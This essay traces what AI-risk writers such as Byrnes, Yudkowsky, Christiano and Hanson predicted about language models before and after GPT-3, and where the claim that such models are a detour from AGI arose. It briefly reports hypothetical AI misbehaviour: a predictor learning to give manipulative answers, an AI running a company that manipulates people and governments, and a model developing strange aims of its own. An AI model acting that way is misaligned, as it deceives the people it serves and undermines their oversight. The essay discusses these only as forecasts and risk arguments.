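Byrnes's main post of that year was *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. In self-supervised learning, engineers hide part of the data and train a system to predict it from the rest. The data can be text, as in next-word training, or video. To predict video well, a system has to predict that a falling rock will stop at the ground, and that a character who says "I'm going to sit down now" will go to a chair rather than start dancing. Byrnes argued that prediction and understanding are closely related. An expert at a lecture, for example, can often finish the speaker's sentences, while someone who is lost can predict only more jargon.

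He opened the post by saying that people should take seriously the possibility of building AGI this way. He also considered the extreme case in which a superintelligent AGI came entirely from self-supervised learning, and called it "a live possibility but far from certain". His two main examples of such learning were GPT-2 and the human brain. He considered GPT-2 a sign of how far the method could go, even with 2019 technology and only text to learn from.

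Byrnes also discussed scaling up the Transformer, the network design GPT-2 uses. He thought researchers would more likely find new designs that worked more like the brain and then reach AGI "shortly thereafter". But he considered it only somewhat less likely, and "not impossible", that they would get there just by making the Transformer enormous. This is incompatible with claim 3. His guess that AGI would soon follow the right design does resemble his 2025 view that little work would separate a promising brain-like AI from superintelligence. He therefore held part of his later theory in 2019, but had not yet ruled out language models as a route to AGI.

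The clearest change is that Byrnes now believes language models are largely limited to what people already know. A reader made a very similar point in the comments on his 2019 post. The reader wrote that if someone trained a "GPT-3" (then just a name for whatever came after GPT-2) on medical textbooks and asked it for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it would report what people had said about curing the disease.

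Byrnes disagreed, and said so even of systems that learn only from text. He thought three conditions had to hold before such a system could go beyond human knowledge, and he was pretty confident of all three:

- Training must push the system to understand the world better than people do. Byrnes imagined a journal article with a gap in it: "We looked at the treated cell in the microscope and it appeared to be ____." A system that understands biology better will fill the gap better, even after it has overtaken every biologist.
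- The system must be capable of that understanding. Byrnes assumed that people would eventually invent good enough algorithms.
- People must be able to get the knowledge out. They could ask the system to fill the same kind of gap for an experiment that nobody has done yet.

The reader accepted that a sufficiently intelligent predictor might understand more than people do, but did not expect it to reveal a cure. It would give the most likely continuation, which would be unreliable if human writing on the subject was unreliable. Byrnes agreed that extracting the knowledge was a hard, unsolved problem. He suggested, among other ideas, putting a special mark on the 50 clearest and most insightful journal articles ever written, then putting the same mark on a question so that the system would answer in that style.

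The reader's objection is an early and fairly exact version of the argument that imitation keeps a system at the human level. It does not quite amount to claim 2, because it is about what a predictor outputs rather than how intelligent it can become. A commenter in another discussion from the period came closer to claim 2, doubting that self-supervised learning alone would lead to AGI because such a system never has to decide what to explore. The commenter expected that solving this problem would lead to something like reward-based training. This doubt is about pure predictors, which today's chatbots are not, because developers also train them with rewards.

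Byrnes's interest in 2019 was mainly in safety. He hoped that a system that only predicted hidden data would make a safe adviser, because gradient descent corrects it for past errors and doesn't reward it for steering the future. He then described how this could go wrong in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. A system that interacts with people and learns how its answers affect them might start giving manipulative answers instead of honest predictions. He added a note to the first post saying he had become less confident in part of it, and later added another saying the whole direction no longer excited him.

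Byrnes was entitled to change his mind, and he left the old post online with its corrections. But a critic can correctly say that he adopted the detour reply after 2019.

### The statements compared with the four claims

None of the people who doubted in this period that language models or similar systems would lead to AGI is known to have expected a fast takeoff. The table lists the statements roughly in the order they appear above. "Opposes" means the writer treated the claim as false or considered its opposite a serious possibility.

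| Author | Date | Venue | Statement | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jimrandomh | 2019 | LessWrong | The small GPT-2 can't tell good things from bad | None |
| Gurkenglas | 2019 | LessWrong | A later GPT could be a source of superintelligence | Opposes 3 |
| Sceptic in the same thread | 2019 | LessWrong | GPT-2 will fail simple formal problems | None |
| Commenter on GPT-2 and safety | 2019 | LessWrong | GPT-2 either improves and helps or doesn't matter | None, since it is conditional |
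| Self-described novice | 2019 | LessWrong | Language models could be superintelligent without what foom requires | Close to 4 |
| Yudkowsky, quoted by MIRI | February 2019 | Newsletter | Little machine learning research carries over directly to AGI safety | None |
| MIRI | March 2019 | Newsletter | GPT-2 shows meaningful progress on language | None |
| MIRI | May 2019 | Review of 2018 | No mention of GPT-2 | None |
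| Shlegeris | November 2019 | Effective Altruism Forum | Powerful machine-learning systems are a worry | None |
| *AN #80*, on MIRI | January 2020 | *Alignment Newsletter* | AGI from current methods is probably impossible to align | None |
| Taylor | 2019 | LessWrong | Arguments for AGI within 20 years are weak | Leans towards 1 |
| Byrnes | 2019 | LessWrong | Self-supervised learning, perhaps even a giant Transformer, could lead to AGI | Opposes 3 |
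| Reader who replied to Byrnes | 2019 | LessWrong | A text predictor will repeat what people have said | Close to 2 |
| Commenter on exploration | About 2019 | Online discussion | Self-supervised learning alone won't reach AGI | Close to 2 |

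## What rival camps predicted before GPT-3

Fast-takeoff proponents left no clear advance prediction about language models, but this counts against them only if others did better. Gradualists, believers in scaling, critics of deep learning and interested outsiders all wrote about AI before May 2020, and we can test their statements against the same conditions.

### Hanson on booms and babblers

In the years before GPT-3, Robin Hanson argued that people expected too much of deep learning. In *This AI Boom Will Also Bust*, a 2016 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compared it to a new kind of pipe that is worth its cost only at the largest sizes. Such pipes would make impressive demonstrations, but most of the value of pipes lies in small ones, so the economy would gain little. Hanson had heard that most firms asking for advanced machine learning really needed cleaner data and linear regression,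 a simple way of fitting a line to it. He concluded that deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades.

Hanson also described what he would expect to see if he was wrong: a prediction industry growing very fast, success across a wide range of uses, and much higher share prices. These signs make his forecast easy to check, although its two decades run until about 2036. Its weak point is the assumption that each new use of deep learning needs plenty of data and skilled staff. GPT-3 undermined that assumption because a user could describe a new task in a sentence or two. But Hanson was writing about the economy rather than AGI, so the post contains none of the four claims.

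In *Better Babblers*, a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested that knowing how to write means knowing which word best fits the words before it. A program can learn which word tends to follow another by counting pairs in a large collection of text. Counting soon fails for longer runs, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs but 10²⁰ runs of five words, nearly all of which never occur in any collection. Machine learning can estimate some of the missing patterns, and Hanson expected it to get slowly better at this. He called talk that relies mostly on the simpler patterns "babbling" and thought it covered most polite conversation, many inspirational speeches and most of what the median student learns.

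Hanson predicted that machines would imitate weak student essays, and that schools would have to work harder to stop students from using these machines. He also expected people to change how they talk to set themselves apart from machines. They might say things that make deeper sense, develop very personal styles, or use insider references that change too fast for a program to follow. But he wrote that in many areas the new methods were "far from enough to achieve human level proficiency", because human knowledge in those areas has a deep structure.

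Hanson, a gradualist, published something close to claim 4, that language models will become widely useful and still not lead to AGI. He foresaw programs that predict words, become common enough to cause problems for schools, and still fall short of people. His forecast doesn't pass the test cleanly, because if a language model learned deep structure, he could say that it had stopped babbling. His prediction about student essays has also held up much better than his prediction about limits.

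After AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that DeepMind's methods might well produce an AGI, but not one that could rapidly improve itself ("foom"), because it would know no more about how to improve its own software than a person knows about how their brain works.

### The dispute over saying it in advance

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about advance predictions in late 2021. Yudkowsky had described the sort of person who believed Hanson in 2008 and was then "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Christiano found this condescending and wrong. He replied that GPT-3 felt much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that it was hard to say who had been surprised unless people stated predictions in advance.

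Yudkowsky granted that Christiano understood AI far better than the people who had simply agreed with Hanson. But he told Christiano that being unsurprised by GPT-2 and GPT-3 in hindsight was not enough, and that forecasters should commit to their predictions beforehand, preferably in public. He gave Dario Amodei, who had worked on both models at OpenAI, some credit for clearly having done this. Critics of the detour reply now hold fast-takeoff proponents to the same standard.

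Christiano answered that he had bet his career on deep learning by leaving theory for practical machine learning. He expected that for the next ten years developers would train powerful systems mostly by having them imitate people over short horizons, meaning in small steps whose results are visible at once. Developers would then adjust the systems with much less feedback on longer tasks. "This has long been my prediction," he wrote, adding that it was why he had become interested in language models. He thought scaling would reach human-level behaviour on short tasks within 10 to 20 years, using between 10¹² and 10¹⁶ parameters, or roughly 6 to 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. He wasn't sure this would be enough to transform the world.

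He also wanted numbers from Yudkowsky, because he could see how to compare two forecasters but not how to grade one alone. In one of his examples, he gives each of eight surprising events a 4 percent chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12 percent. If the events are independent and none of them happens, Christiano's forecasts fit the record better by a factor of

(0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.

If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky's fit better by a factor of

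(0.12 ÷ 0.04) × (0.88 ÷ 0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6.

A forecaster who says only that a trend may continue or break can't gain or lose anything this way, and Yudkowsky admitted that this was roughly his position on most trends.

They did find one event to disagree about, an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad for school students. Yudkowsky put the chance that an AI would be capable of this by the end of 2025 at more than 16 percent. Christiano began below 4 percent, then moved to about 8 percent after finding ten years of past papers easier than he remembered. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The result modestly favours Yudkowsky, who had given it at least twice the probability Christiano had, though both had thought it unlikely. However, the winning systems were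 trained by imitation and then with rewards, which is close to the method Christiano had described.

Yudkowsky also said in the exchange that he doubted anyone could reliably rule out an achievement in AI more than about two years ahead, except in the clearest cases. Someone who believes this has little reason to announce that language models will never lead to AGI, which may partly explain why nobody can point to such an announcement from him. But it also makes it harder for him to claim he knew all along that they wouldn't.

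### What Christiano had written

Before 2020, Christiano's main statement about current methods was *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016). He wrote that there was a more than 10 percent chance that people might build AGI without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He thought that if this was possible at all, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years. His reason was that over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think.

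This is a public, dated, but cautious rejection of claim 1, that current methods in general will not reach AGI. "More than 10 percent" is a lower limit, and it is consistent with believing that AGI will probably need new ideas. Christiano mainly wanted to show that the possibility deserved research, which would be true whether the probability was 15 percent or 60.

The essay fits his 2021 answer less well. He wrote that if people built a superhuman AGI with existing methods, they would "most likely" train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for results. He thought extending other methods beyond human performance would take new ideas. His example was an AI that runs a company, learns to maximise profit, and may learn to manipulate people and influence governments in the process. A reader in 2016 would have expected something more like AlphaZero than GPT-3.

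The two statements are compatible because in 2021 he was describing powerful systems of the next decade, not superhuman ones. He might have expected imitation to carry AI to about the human level and rewards to take it further. His older safety proposals relied on imitation, which gives him some support, although he warned in 2016 that scaling it might stop working. His long interest in imitation is well documented, but the forecast that it would dominate the training of powerful AI is hard to find in these texts.

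Christiano's best-known essay on the speed of progress, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), does not show whether he foresaw language models either. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. Even that would transform the economy, so growth should speed up before AGI arrives. The argument works for any kind of AI that improves by degrees, so Christiano could be right about takeoff whether or not he foresaw language models. He and Yudkowsky discussed the essay in September 2021, with Yudkowsky commenting on it passage by passage.

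### What believers in scaling had put in writing

The people who expected most from larger networks also left fewer clear forecasts than their reputation suggests. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has the longest record. Gwern Branwen recalled in 2023 that Legg had predicted in his early writings that deep learning would take off and reach the human level in the mid-2020s. Legg based this partly on the growth of computing power, which proved a good guide, and partly on the belief that neuroscientists were finally discovering how the brain works. Gwern noted that the leading systems owed little to that research. Legg's forecast conflicts with claim 1, but it was about neural networks in general and did not address text specifically.

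Amodei is harder to assess. Gwern thought his idea of AI as a "big blob of compute" had aged well, but added that he had published little. Amodei did help to write OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which came out a few months before GPT-3 and showed that a language model's average training penalty falls smoothly as its developers use more computing power. *The Scaling Hypothesis* uses the version of the law that OpenAI later fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller relatives,

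L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where L is the penalty and C is the computing power, measured in days of work by a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second. GPT-3 used 3,640 such days, which gives a penalty of about 1.73. Every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the penalty by about 10 percent. The earlier paper was a real advance prediction, since a bigger model could have departed from the curve. But it was a prediction about the penalty, and nobody knew which abilities would appear at which point on the curve.

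Gwern pressed this point in another argument in 2021. Someone had claimed that GPT-3 was fairly predictable because it was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. Gwern asked who had predicted in 2018 that a model with at least about ten times GPT-2's parameters would learn tasks from a few examples. The other person knew of nobody and replied that this was a far more specific question. That reply is fair if the dispute is about trends, but people worry about takeoff because of what AI will be able to do.

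John Schulman, who helped to lead reinforcement learning research at OpenAI, told the physicist and podcaster Hsu in 2019 that GPT-2 had surprised probably everyone there. It made him think there was hardly any limit to what such a network could compute with the right training data. If developers kept improving the language model, he said, "it's not clear what it won't be able to do". He was opposing claim 3, that language models will not reach AGI, but he did not commit himself to the view that they will. Hsu's co-host, who had studied linguistics at MIT in the 1980s, admitted that he would have bet heavily against GPT-2's method. The usual view at MIT then was that machine translation would never work.

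Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, went further that October. In an interview quoted in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, he argued that perfect prediction of the next word would be "the equivalent of understanding". No language model predicts perfectly, so a model's failures could not have refuted this claim.

Gwern published his own defence of scaling only after GPT-3. In it, he wrote that he had been highly sceptical when he first became interested in AI in 2004, but that scaling had looked more plausible every year since 2010. He had still never been convinced by the case for learning intelligence from text, because it felt too much like a magic trick. He accepted that a program that predicted text well enough would have to be intelligent, but thought it might need more text than exists, an absurdly large network or a different design. He knew of nobody who had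 made a numerical prediction of where GPT-3's abilities would appear.

### Was nearly everybody wrong?

In 2023 Gwern defended Yudkowsky's record by arguing that "everyone except Shane Legg" had misjudged the prospects and timing of deep learning. He recalled that in 2008 neural networks could do little more than read handwritten digits. Yudkowsky's main objection had been that nobody could make such opaque systems safe. His error, which Gwern shared, was to think that they were a very long way off.

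The claim is too strong. In 2020 Gwern had exempted five people, including Sutskever, Amodei and Hans Moravec, who had predicted that affordable computers would match the brain in the 2020s. By 2023 he had found faults in some of their forecasts, but also in Legg's. Nobody meets a standard that strict, and relaxing it would include several people again. Christiano's 2016 essay also looks reasonable today, although deep learning had already had several years of success by then.

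Gwern was right that the surprise was very widespread, and the laboratories' behaviour is better evidence of this than anyone's memory. GPT-3 cost an estimated 5 million dollars to train, which Google could easily have afforded. Yet five months after OpenAI announced it, no other organisation had trained a comparable model even a tenth of its size. Neither DeepMind nor Google's other AI laboratory had bet on enlarging one simple design. Gwern's explanation was that DeepMind expected to find the right algorithms piece by piece, like copying a brain module by module, and that the other laboratory cared more about products.

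This defence only covers neural networks in general. It explains why Yudkowsky might have overlooked language models in 2008, but overlooking them is different from predicting that they would become useful and then fail to reach AGI.

### Marcus and Alexander on GPT-2

The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Sutskever in January 2020. He treated GPT-2 as a test of the philosopher John Locke's idea that a mind learns nearly everything from experience, because GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or notion of objects, space or time and learned only from a huge amount of text. Marcus praised its fluency and its ability to stay on a topic, but he also found basic errors. When he prompted it for the number of trophies on a table after someone puts down two and adds another, the output was five. In another output, a person who grew up in Hamburg speaks fluent English. GPT-2 got 20.6 percent right on a small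 benchmark Marcus had made.

Marcus argued that prediction is only a part of understanding. Readers of Shakespeare can't predict that he will compare someone to a summer's day, yet they understand the line. They work out what the words describe in the world and keep track of it. Marcus thought GPT-2 could not do this at all. He concluded in The Gradient that Locke's idea had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

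Marcus clearly leaned towards claim 3, but most of his statements described GPT-2 as it was, and the words "so far" limit his conclusion to models that already existed. His examples would have made a good forecast if he had added that a model a hundred times the size would still miscount the trophies. He also wasn't defending a theory of sudden takeoff. He had been making similar criticisms of neural networks for years.

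Scott Alexander took the opposite side in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, an essay he published on his blog in 2019, within days of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2. The title contradicts the idea that GPT-2 was a detour, but it leaves open whether later steps toward AGI would need a different design.

### Whether the fast-takeoff record was unusual

Like many others, fast-takeoff proponents failed to foresee what language models would become. Believers in scaling did best, more because OpenAI spent money on a result that most laboratories did not expect than because of their published forecasts. Gradualists did not do much better than fast-takeoff proponents at predicting language models specifically.

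Gradualists also had less need to name language models beforehand, because they expect AI to grow steadily more useful and can point to the models as an example of that. Fast-takeoff proponents who want to set the same models aside need a reason to treat them as an exception.

Before GPT-3, doubts about language models were common among people who were not defending a fast takeoff. Hanson thought that programs that predict words would get better at babbling without reaching the human level in many areas, and Christiano expected superhuman AI to come from reinforcement learning rather than imitation. A fast-takeoff proponent's later recollection of similar doubts is therefore quite believable, though it is not an advance prediction.

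## When the detour reply was first stated, and by whom

In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared, Byrnes published an argument that language models might never become AGI. The self-described novice on LessWrong had sketched something similar the year before, but Byrnes is the only person now known for defending a sharp takeoff who is on record with such a detailed argument that early. Byrnes did not connect the argument to takeoff at the time. He was doing so by 2023, when he argued with Christiano, and he published the whole theory in 2025.

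### Byrnes on GPT-3

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), Byrnes asked whether engineers could reach AGI just by enlarging the Transformer, the network design that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share. He mainly wanted to show that the answer was not obviously yes. He rated his confidence as very low and wrote that he had almost deleted the post.

Byrnes began by arguing that a network may be able to imitate an algorithm and still be hopelessly slow at it. AlphaZero looks ahead in a game using a search procedure that DeepMind's engineers wrote by hand. He guessed that an ordinary network that had to discover and run such a search by itself might be a million times less efficient. If AGI depends on some kind of computation that Transformers do this inefficiently, making them bigger will not help much.

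Byrnes thought the computation might be a kind of search. In his view, the brain understands what it sees by searching for a model that could have produced it. He gave the example of reading a handwritten digit, which most networks learn to do by going straight from the picture to the answer. A program that works more like the brain has a separate model of how people write each digit, and it picks the one that best accounts for the picture. The brain can also combine models if they are compatible, as "purple" and "jar" are but "stationary" and "dancing" are not. And it can keep searching, which is why someone who stares at a photograph for a minute may suddenly see a camouflaged animal in it.

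He did not dismiss GPT-3 as a parrot. He strongly believed that it had picked up human-like concepts and could combine them, and he suggested that its 96 layers had learnt to approximate the brain's search. But he expected the approximation to fall short in three ways:

- *Learning new concepts.* A later GPT could learn to use a physics term such as "quantum capacitance" from many texts that use it. Byrnes doubted that it could learn the idea permanently from one good explanation, as a person can, and doubted even more that it could invent the idea.
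- *Thinking for longer.* If the layers reproduce only the first tenth of a second of the brain's search, the model never gets any further.
- *Unusual cases.* One kind of computation imitating another will probably go wrong in situations far from its training. Byrnes was least sure of this.

A commenter soon challenged the point about thinking time, noting that GPT-3 could answer some questions correctly only when the prompt encouraged it to talk through the problem, using its own text as scratch paper. Byrnes agreed that this helped to some extent, but he doubted that it would let a model form an idea, store it as a unit and then build on it. Developers have since trained language models to reason at length in writing, so the point about thinking time has aged badly. His doubt about learning new concepts became central to his later argument.

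In the post, Byrnes made a weak version of claim 3, that language models will not reach AGI. He concluded only that it was "very possible" that something more like the brain would eventually overtake Transformers. When a reader took this for an emphatic no, Byrnes replied that he did not feel emphatic and would not be shocked if somebody filled the gaps by attaching a memory or a search procedure to a Transformer. He did not predict that language models would become widely useful. In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agreed with even most of the post.

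### Yudkowsky's shallow and deep intelligence

Yudkowsky came closest to the detour reply in September and October 2021, in written conversations that MIRI published. In one of them, Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), the AI-safety researcher Richard Ngo asked how much GPT-3 supported the gradualists' view. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", meaning Dario Amodei's belief in scaling. But GPT-3 had not convinced him that a network of the same design with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, about 1,700 times as many, would match a person.

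Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI that went beyond adding layers. He did not describe them, because a correct theory would help people build AGI and an incorrect one would make a bad argument. As a result, nobody else can check what role, if any, language models played in them. Ngo also asked whether he had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would be able to do before AGI. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in particular came to mind and that his theory rarely allowed such predictions, so he was not claiming to have foreseen the detour.

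Much of the conversation was about the significance of GPT-3's abilities. Ngo imagined a successor that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that a system with no talent for science could do this by repeating arguments from the internet, as a person with a good memory might. He asked whether the system would instead make good arguments that no professor had ever made. He suspected that systems produced by gradient descent without much general intelligence would stay below the level of a village idiot.

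Ngo called this a strong prediction, but it was hard to test. Yudkowsky thought many published papers were only rearranged scientific sentences, so even a language model whose papers impressed reviewers would not have proved him wrong.

On 14 September, before this exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky commented on Christiano's essay about takeoff. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he granted that people may look back on GPT-3 as a forerunner of AGI, but said "it isn't transforming society because it's not over the social-transformation threshold". He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which produced hardly any power an hour before it started a sustained chain reaction, even though it was almost able to sustain one. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

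Yudkowsky based this on a distinction between shallow and deep intelligence. He argued that gradient descent memorises huge numbers of shallow patterns, so GPT-3 could deal with a wide range of subjects without being as deeply general as a chimpanzee. He took human evolution as evidence that deep generality also exists and that a fairly small change can produce it, since brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people could also build spaceships. He conceded that systems made only of stacked Transformers develop somewhat more as Christiano expected, but he did not think this showed that such systems would transform the economy before someone found deep intelligence.

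This contains much of the detour reply, namely that one kind of AI improves fairly smoothly and the kind that takes off has yet to be invented. Yudkowsky expected the first kind to make some money. He thought flawless machine translation might arrive years before AGI, but that laws on trade and migration would stop it from doubling the world economy.

But he did not treat language models as a separate line of development from AGI. He thought the first deeply general AI might also have the shallow abilities that gradient descent produces, such as writing code. In the same commentary he used GPT-3 as evidence for his own side, saying that many abilities had seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that GPT-3's generality refuted Hanson. He was therefore treating language models as a guide to takeoff, contrary to the detour reply.

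### What Yudkowsky and Bensinger admitted

Yudkowsky and Bensinger have both said that AI did not develop as they expected. In a written exchange in September 2021 with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, Yudkowsky said that deep learning in the 2010s had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than he had suggested when arguing with Hanson. He was conceding that he had underestimated the method, but not that takeoff would be slower.

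He used the admission to argue that takeoff might begin sooner. He was confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, with access to its own code, could improve itself to superintelligence. Since reality had been more extreme than he expected, he thought a less capable AI might also manage it. He added that methods which scale easily are likely to do interesting things first, so they are also easier to push into runaway improvement. That makes a method like deep learning a leading candidate for a takeoff.

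His next admission came in a podcast interview in spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said that GPT-4 had in some respects gone slightly further than he had expected such methods to go. That expectation sounds like a private version of claim 3, but he did not say when he had formed it, and he was reporting that it had turned out partly wrong. He also did not now think the danger lay elsewhere, and would say only that GPT-5 was more likely than not to leave the world intact.

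In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization* (2023), Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was "kind of on the threshold and neither here nor there". He had expected a clearer change from systems that are not generally intelligent to systems that are. This counts against the fast-takeoff view more than the remark about how far GPT-4 had come, because the theory includes a sharp threshold and he placed GPT-4 on it rather than on either side. There could still be a sudden jump later.

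Bensinger's admission, also from 2023, is most relevant to claim 4, that language models will become widely useful and still not lead to AGI. He wrote that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 does so early, for instance before it could match people in general science. He was answering critics who thought MIRI's case for danger had assumed that AI would be bad at understanding language. Bensinger denied this, saying MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand people perfectly well and had worried about whether it would share their goals.

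He was therefore wrong only about the order in which the abilities would arrive. But claim 4 is largely a prediction that fluent, useful language programs would arrive before AGI. If Bensinger is right about what the two of them expected, neither had foreseen the detour, even privately.

### The brain as a rival design

In his 2025 essay on foom, Byrnes developed his doubts of 2020 into a theory of takeoff. He argued that we know a better learning algorithm exists because people have one. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million units with much the same structure, and he believes that it starts with almost no knowledge and learns nearly everything. Its design cannot be very long, because people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body. Yet that design, which has hardly changed since our ancestors lived on the African savannah,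 enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works. Byrnes reasons that if one of them were complete and correct, somebody could turn it into a program that does whatever a person can do. He guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a program from scratch, using about a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that would cost about 13,000 dollars at the 2025 prices that one of his readers quoted.

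Once such a program could think like a person, its owners could run it faster and make a million copies that shared what they learned. Byrnes already considers this superintelligence, so he does not think a sharp takeoff requires an AI to redesign itself.

He also thinks, for example, that language models will never write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, whatever developers add to them. This prediction could prove false, but he explicitly declined to argue for it in the essay, so a reader who expects language models to succeed will find little there to change their mind.

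### Objections from readers

Several readers questioned whether the brain's algorithm is simple. One found it incoherent to use the brain to argue for something simpler than a language model, since the brain is messier. Byrnes can answer that he means the brain's learning rules, which have to fit in the genome, not the complex connections in an adult brain. Another reader replied that genes may not contain all the rules, because other machinery could build parts of the algorithm as the brain develops.

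Some also doubted that a gaming card would be enough. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each corresponds to a one-byte parameter, a comparable program needs 100 terabytes of memory, more than 3,000 times what the largest gaming card of 2025 could hold. The assumption is crude, but if it is even roughly right, a small group could not build such a system on cheap hardware. The jump could still be sudden, but governments could more easily see it coming.

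One reader accepted that language models would stall but, unlike Byrnes, saw no reason to expect anyone to find the brain's algorithm within ten years, since neuroscientists had long looked for it without success. Another answered that experiments were getting cheaper. A training run with about as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³, cost roughly 200,000 dollars in 2025 and might cost 30,000 five years later. Byrnes guessed that the new AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years. He could be wrong about the timing and still be right that the takeoff will be sharp.

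Byrnes raised the main gradualist objection himself. The objection is that developers can copy and speed up an AI before it thinks like a person, which would make up for its faults, so useful brain-like AI should appear well before superintelligence. He replied that something would have to hold the system back after it had become impressive, even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he could not think of what that would be. This reply is not very strong, since engineers often discover what holds a technology back only when they try to improve it.

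Another reader disputed the claim that language models can't get beyond what people already know. Developers now train them by rewarding correct answers, and a computer can check a mathematical proof even if no person has found it before.

### Byrnes after the coding agents

By early 2026, language models could carry out long programming jobs on their own. In February, an interviewer who was a career software engineer told Byrnes that he hardly looked at his own code any more. Byrnes had not tried these coding agents but believed the reports. He said he had never had a firm opinion about how far language models would get, and that if he had been forced to guess earlier, their abilities would probably have surprised him.

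He also stopped saying that language models would plateau. He now thought this had been the wrong word, since chess programs keep getting better at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He said instead that in some abilities, language models will never equal a human brain. This is a retreat from what "plateau" suggests, although the 2025 essay had already said that language models would keep getting better and cheaper.

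As an example, Byrnes imagined spending a year inventing a strange programming language and putting none of it online. He guessed that he would use it better than the coding agent Claude Code. His larger example was a sealed box containing millions of language models, with a virtual world to explore and no new human data for thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, mathematics and the modern economy, but he thinks the models would not.

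Byrnes's reason is still the one he gave in 2020 about learning new concepts. A language model stores most of its knowledge in its parameters, which normally stay fixed while people use it, and it can take in only a limited amount of new text at a time. Byrnes allowed that a model might come up with an important new concept in mathematics, but he doubted that it could then play with the concept for months, build another on top of it, and so on. A single new proof, however impressive, would therefore not refute him, though a series of AI-made theories that each depended on the last would come much closer.

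In a written discussion, someone suggested getting around this by having a million copies of a model each gather a week of experience, then training the next model on all of it, much as one human generation teaches the next. Byrnes replied that the models would make mistakes, learn them as facts and make worse mistakes as a result. Another participant thought that experiments and human reviewers could catch the errors. They disagreed about whether models can find out which of their new ideas are correct, which developers can test.

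Byrnes also argued that reward-based training adds less than it seems to. He cited research finding that a model trained this way usually gives answers the original model would have reached within a thousand attempts. Making a one-in-a-thousand answer reliable takes about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Next-word training supplies hundreds or thousands of bits, because a network with random parameters would almost never produce the answer. But he warned that the leading companies might have better methods than those outsiders can study.

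He and the interviewer compared language models to aeroplanes and the AI they both fear to rockets. A heat tile invented for a spacecraft does not improve aeroplanes, and better wings will not take anyone to the Moon. The comparison makes the detour reply easy to understand, but it assumes that the two kinds of AI have little in common, which is what the critics dispute.

### Who holds the reply

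Byrnes holds the detour reply in full, but Yudkowsky does not. In a 2023 talk, Yudkowsky guessed that superintelligence was zero to two breakthroughs away, each as big as the Transformer. If the number is zero, language models are early versions of AGI. He has also allowed that a later GPT plus a few other things might be enough. In the spring 2023 interview, he described how language models could become dangerous. He said a model must be at least as clever as a clever person to predict what that person will write, and he suspected that at some point a mind with its own strange aims would form inside it. He had already argued in 2018 that a perfect imitator would be a superintelligence.

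A fast takeoff could still happen without any detour if language models are only one or two breakthroughs short of AGI. A reader of the talk explained that language models already exceed people in some ways, so if they lack a single ingredient, the first system to have it might combine general intelligence with all those advantages at once. This argument assumes that language models are already most of an AGI, so Byrnes cannot use it, because he expects something else to replace them.

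In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that "it isn't clear". They recall that people used to say language models could think only in a single pass, and they point out that the models now write long chains of reasoning and review them. Byrnes had made nearly the same complaint about GPT-3's layers in 2020. Yudkowsky and Soares take this change as a sign that researchers overcome such limits. They add that another approach may reach superintelligence soon even if language models don't, so their warning does not depend on the answer.

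After GPT-3, many people in AI safety increasingly treated language models as the likely route to AGI. *How I’m thinking about GPT-N*, a post from about January 2022, quotes a researcher who wrote in July 2021 that the only alignment people would get might be for AI built with existing methods, and perhaps very soon. According to the same post, MIRI had been fairly open about shifting its work towards aligning Transformers. MIRI would have had less reason to make this shift if it had adopted the detour reply.

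### Whether anyone switched sides

Strictly speaking, people move the goalposts only if they accept a test and then reject it when the result goes against them. In this case, someone would have had to say that language models were a path to AGI, or that their progress would show how fast takeoff would be, and later deny it.

A participant in the discussion of *A Bear Case*, a 2025 LessWrong post, comes close. In 2022, after looking at GPT-3.5, this person could not imagine further progress without immediate superintelligence. By 2025, they thought that language models had used up most of their potential for general reasoning and called later improvements "window dressing". The participant had switched from rejecting claim 3 to accepting it, but said so openly and did not use the change to defend a fast takeoff. The new view was also a poor forecast, since coding agents became good enough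 the following year to change how programmers work.

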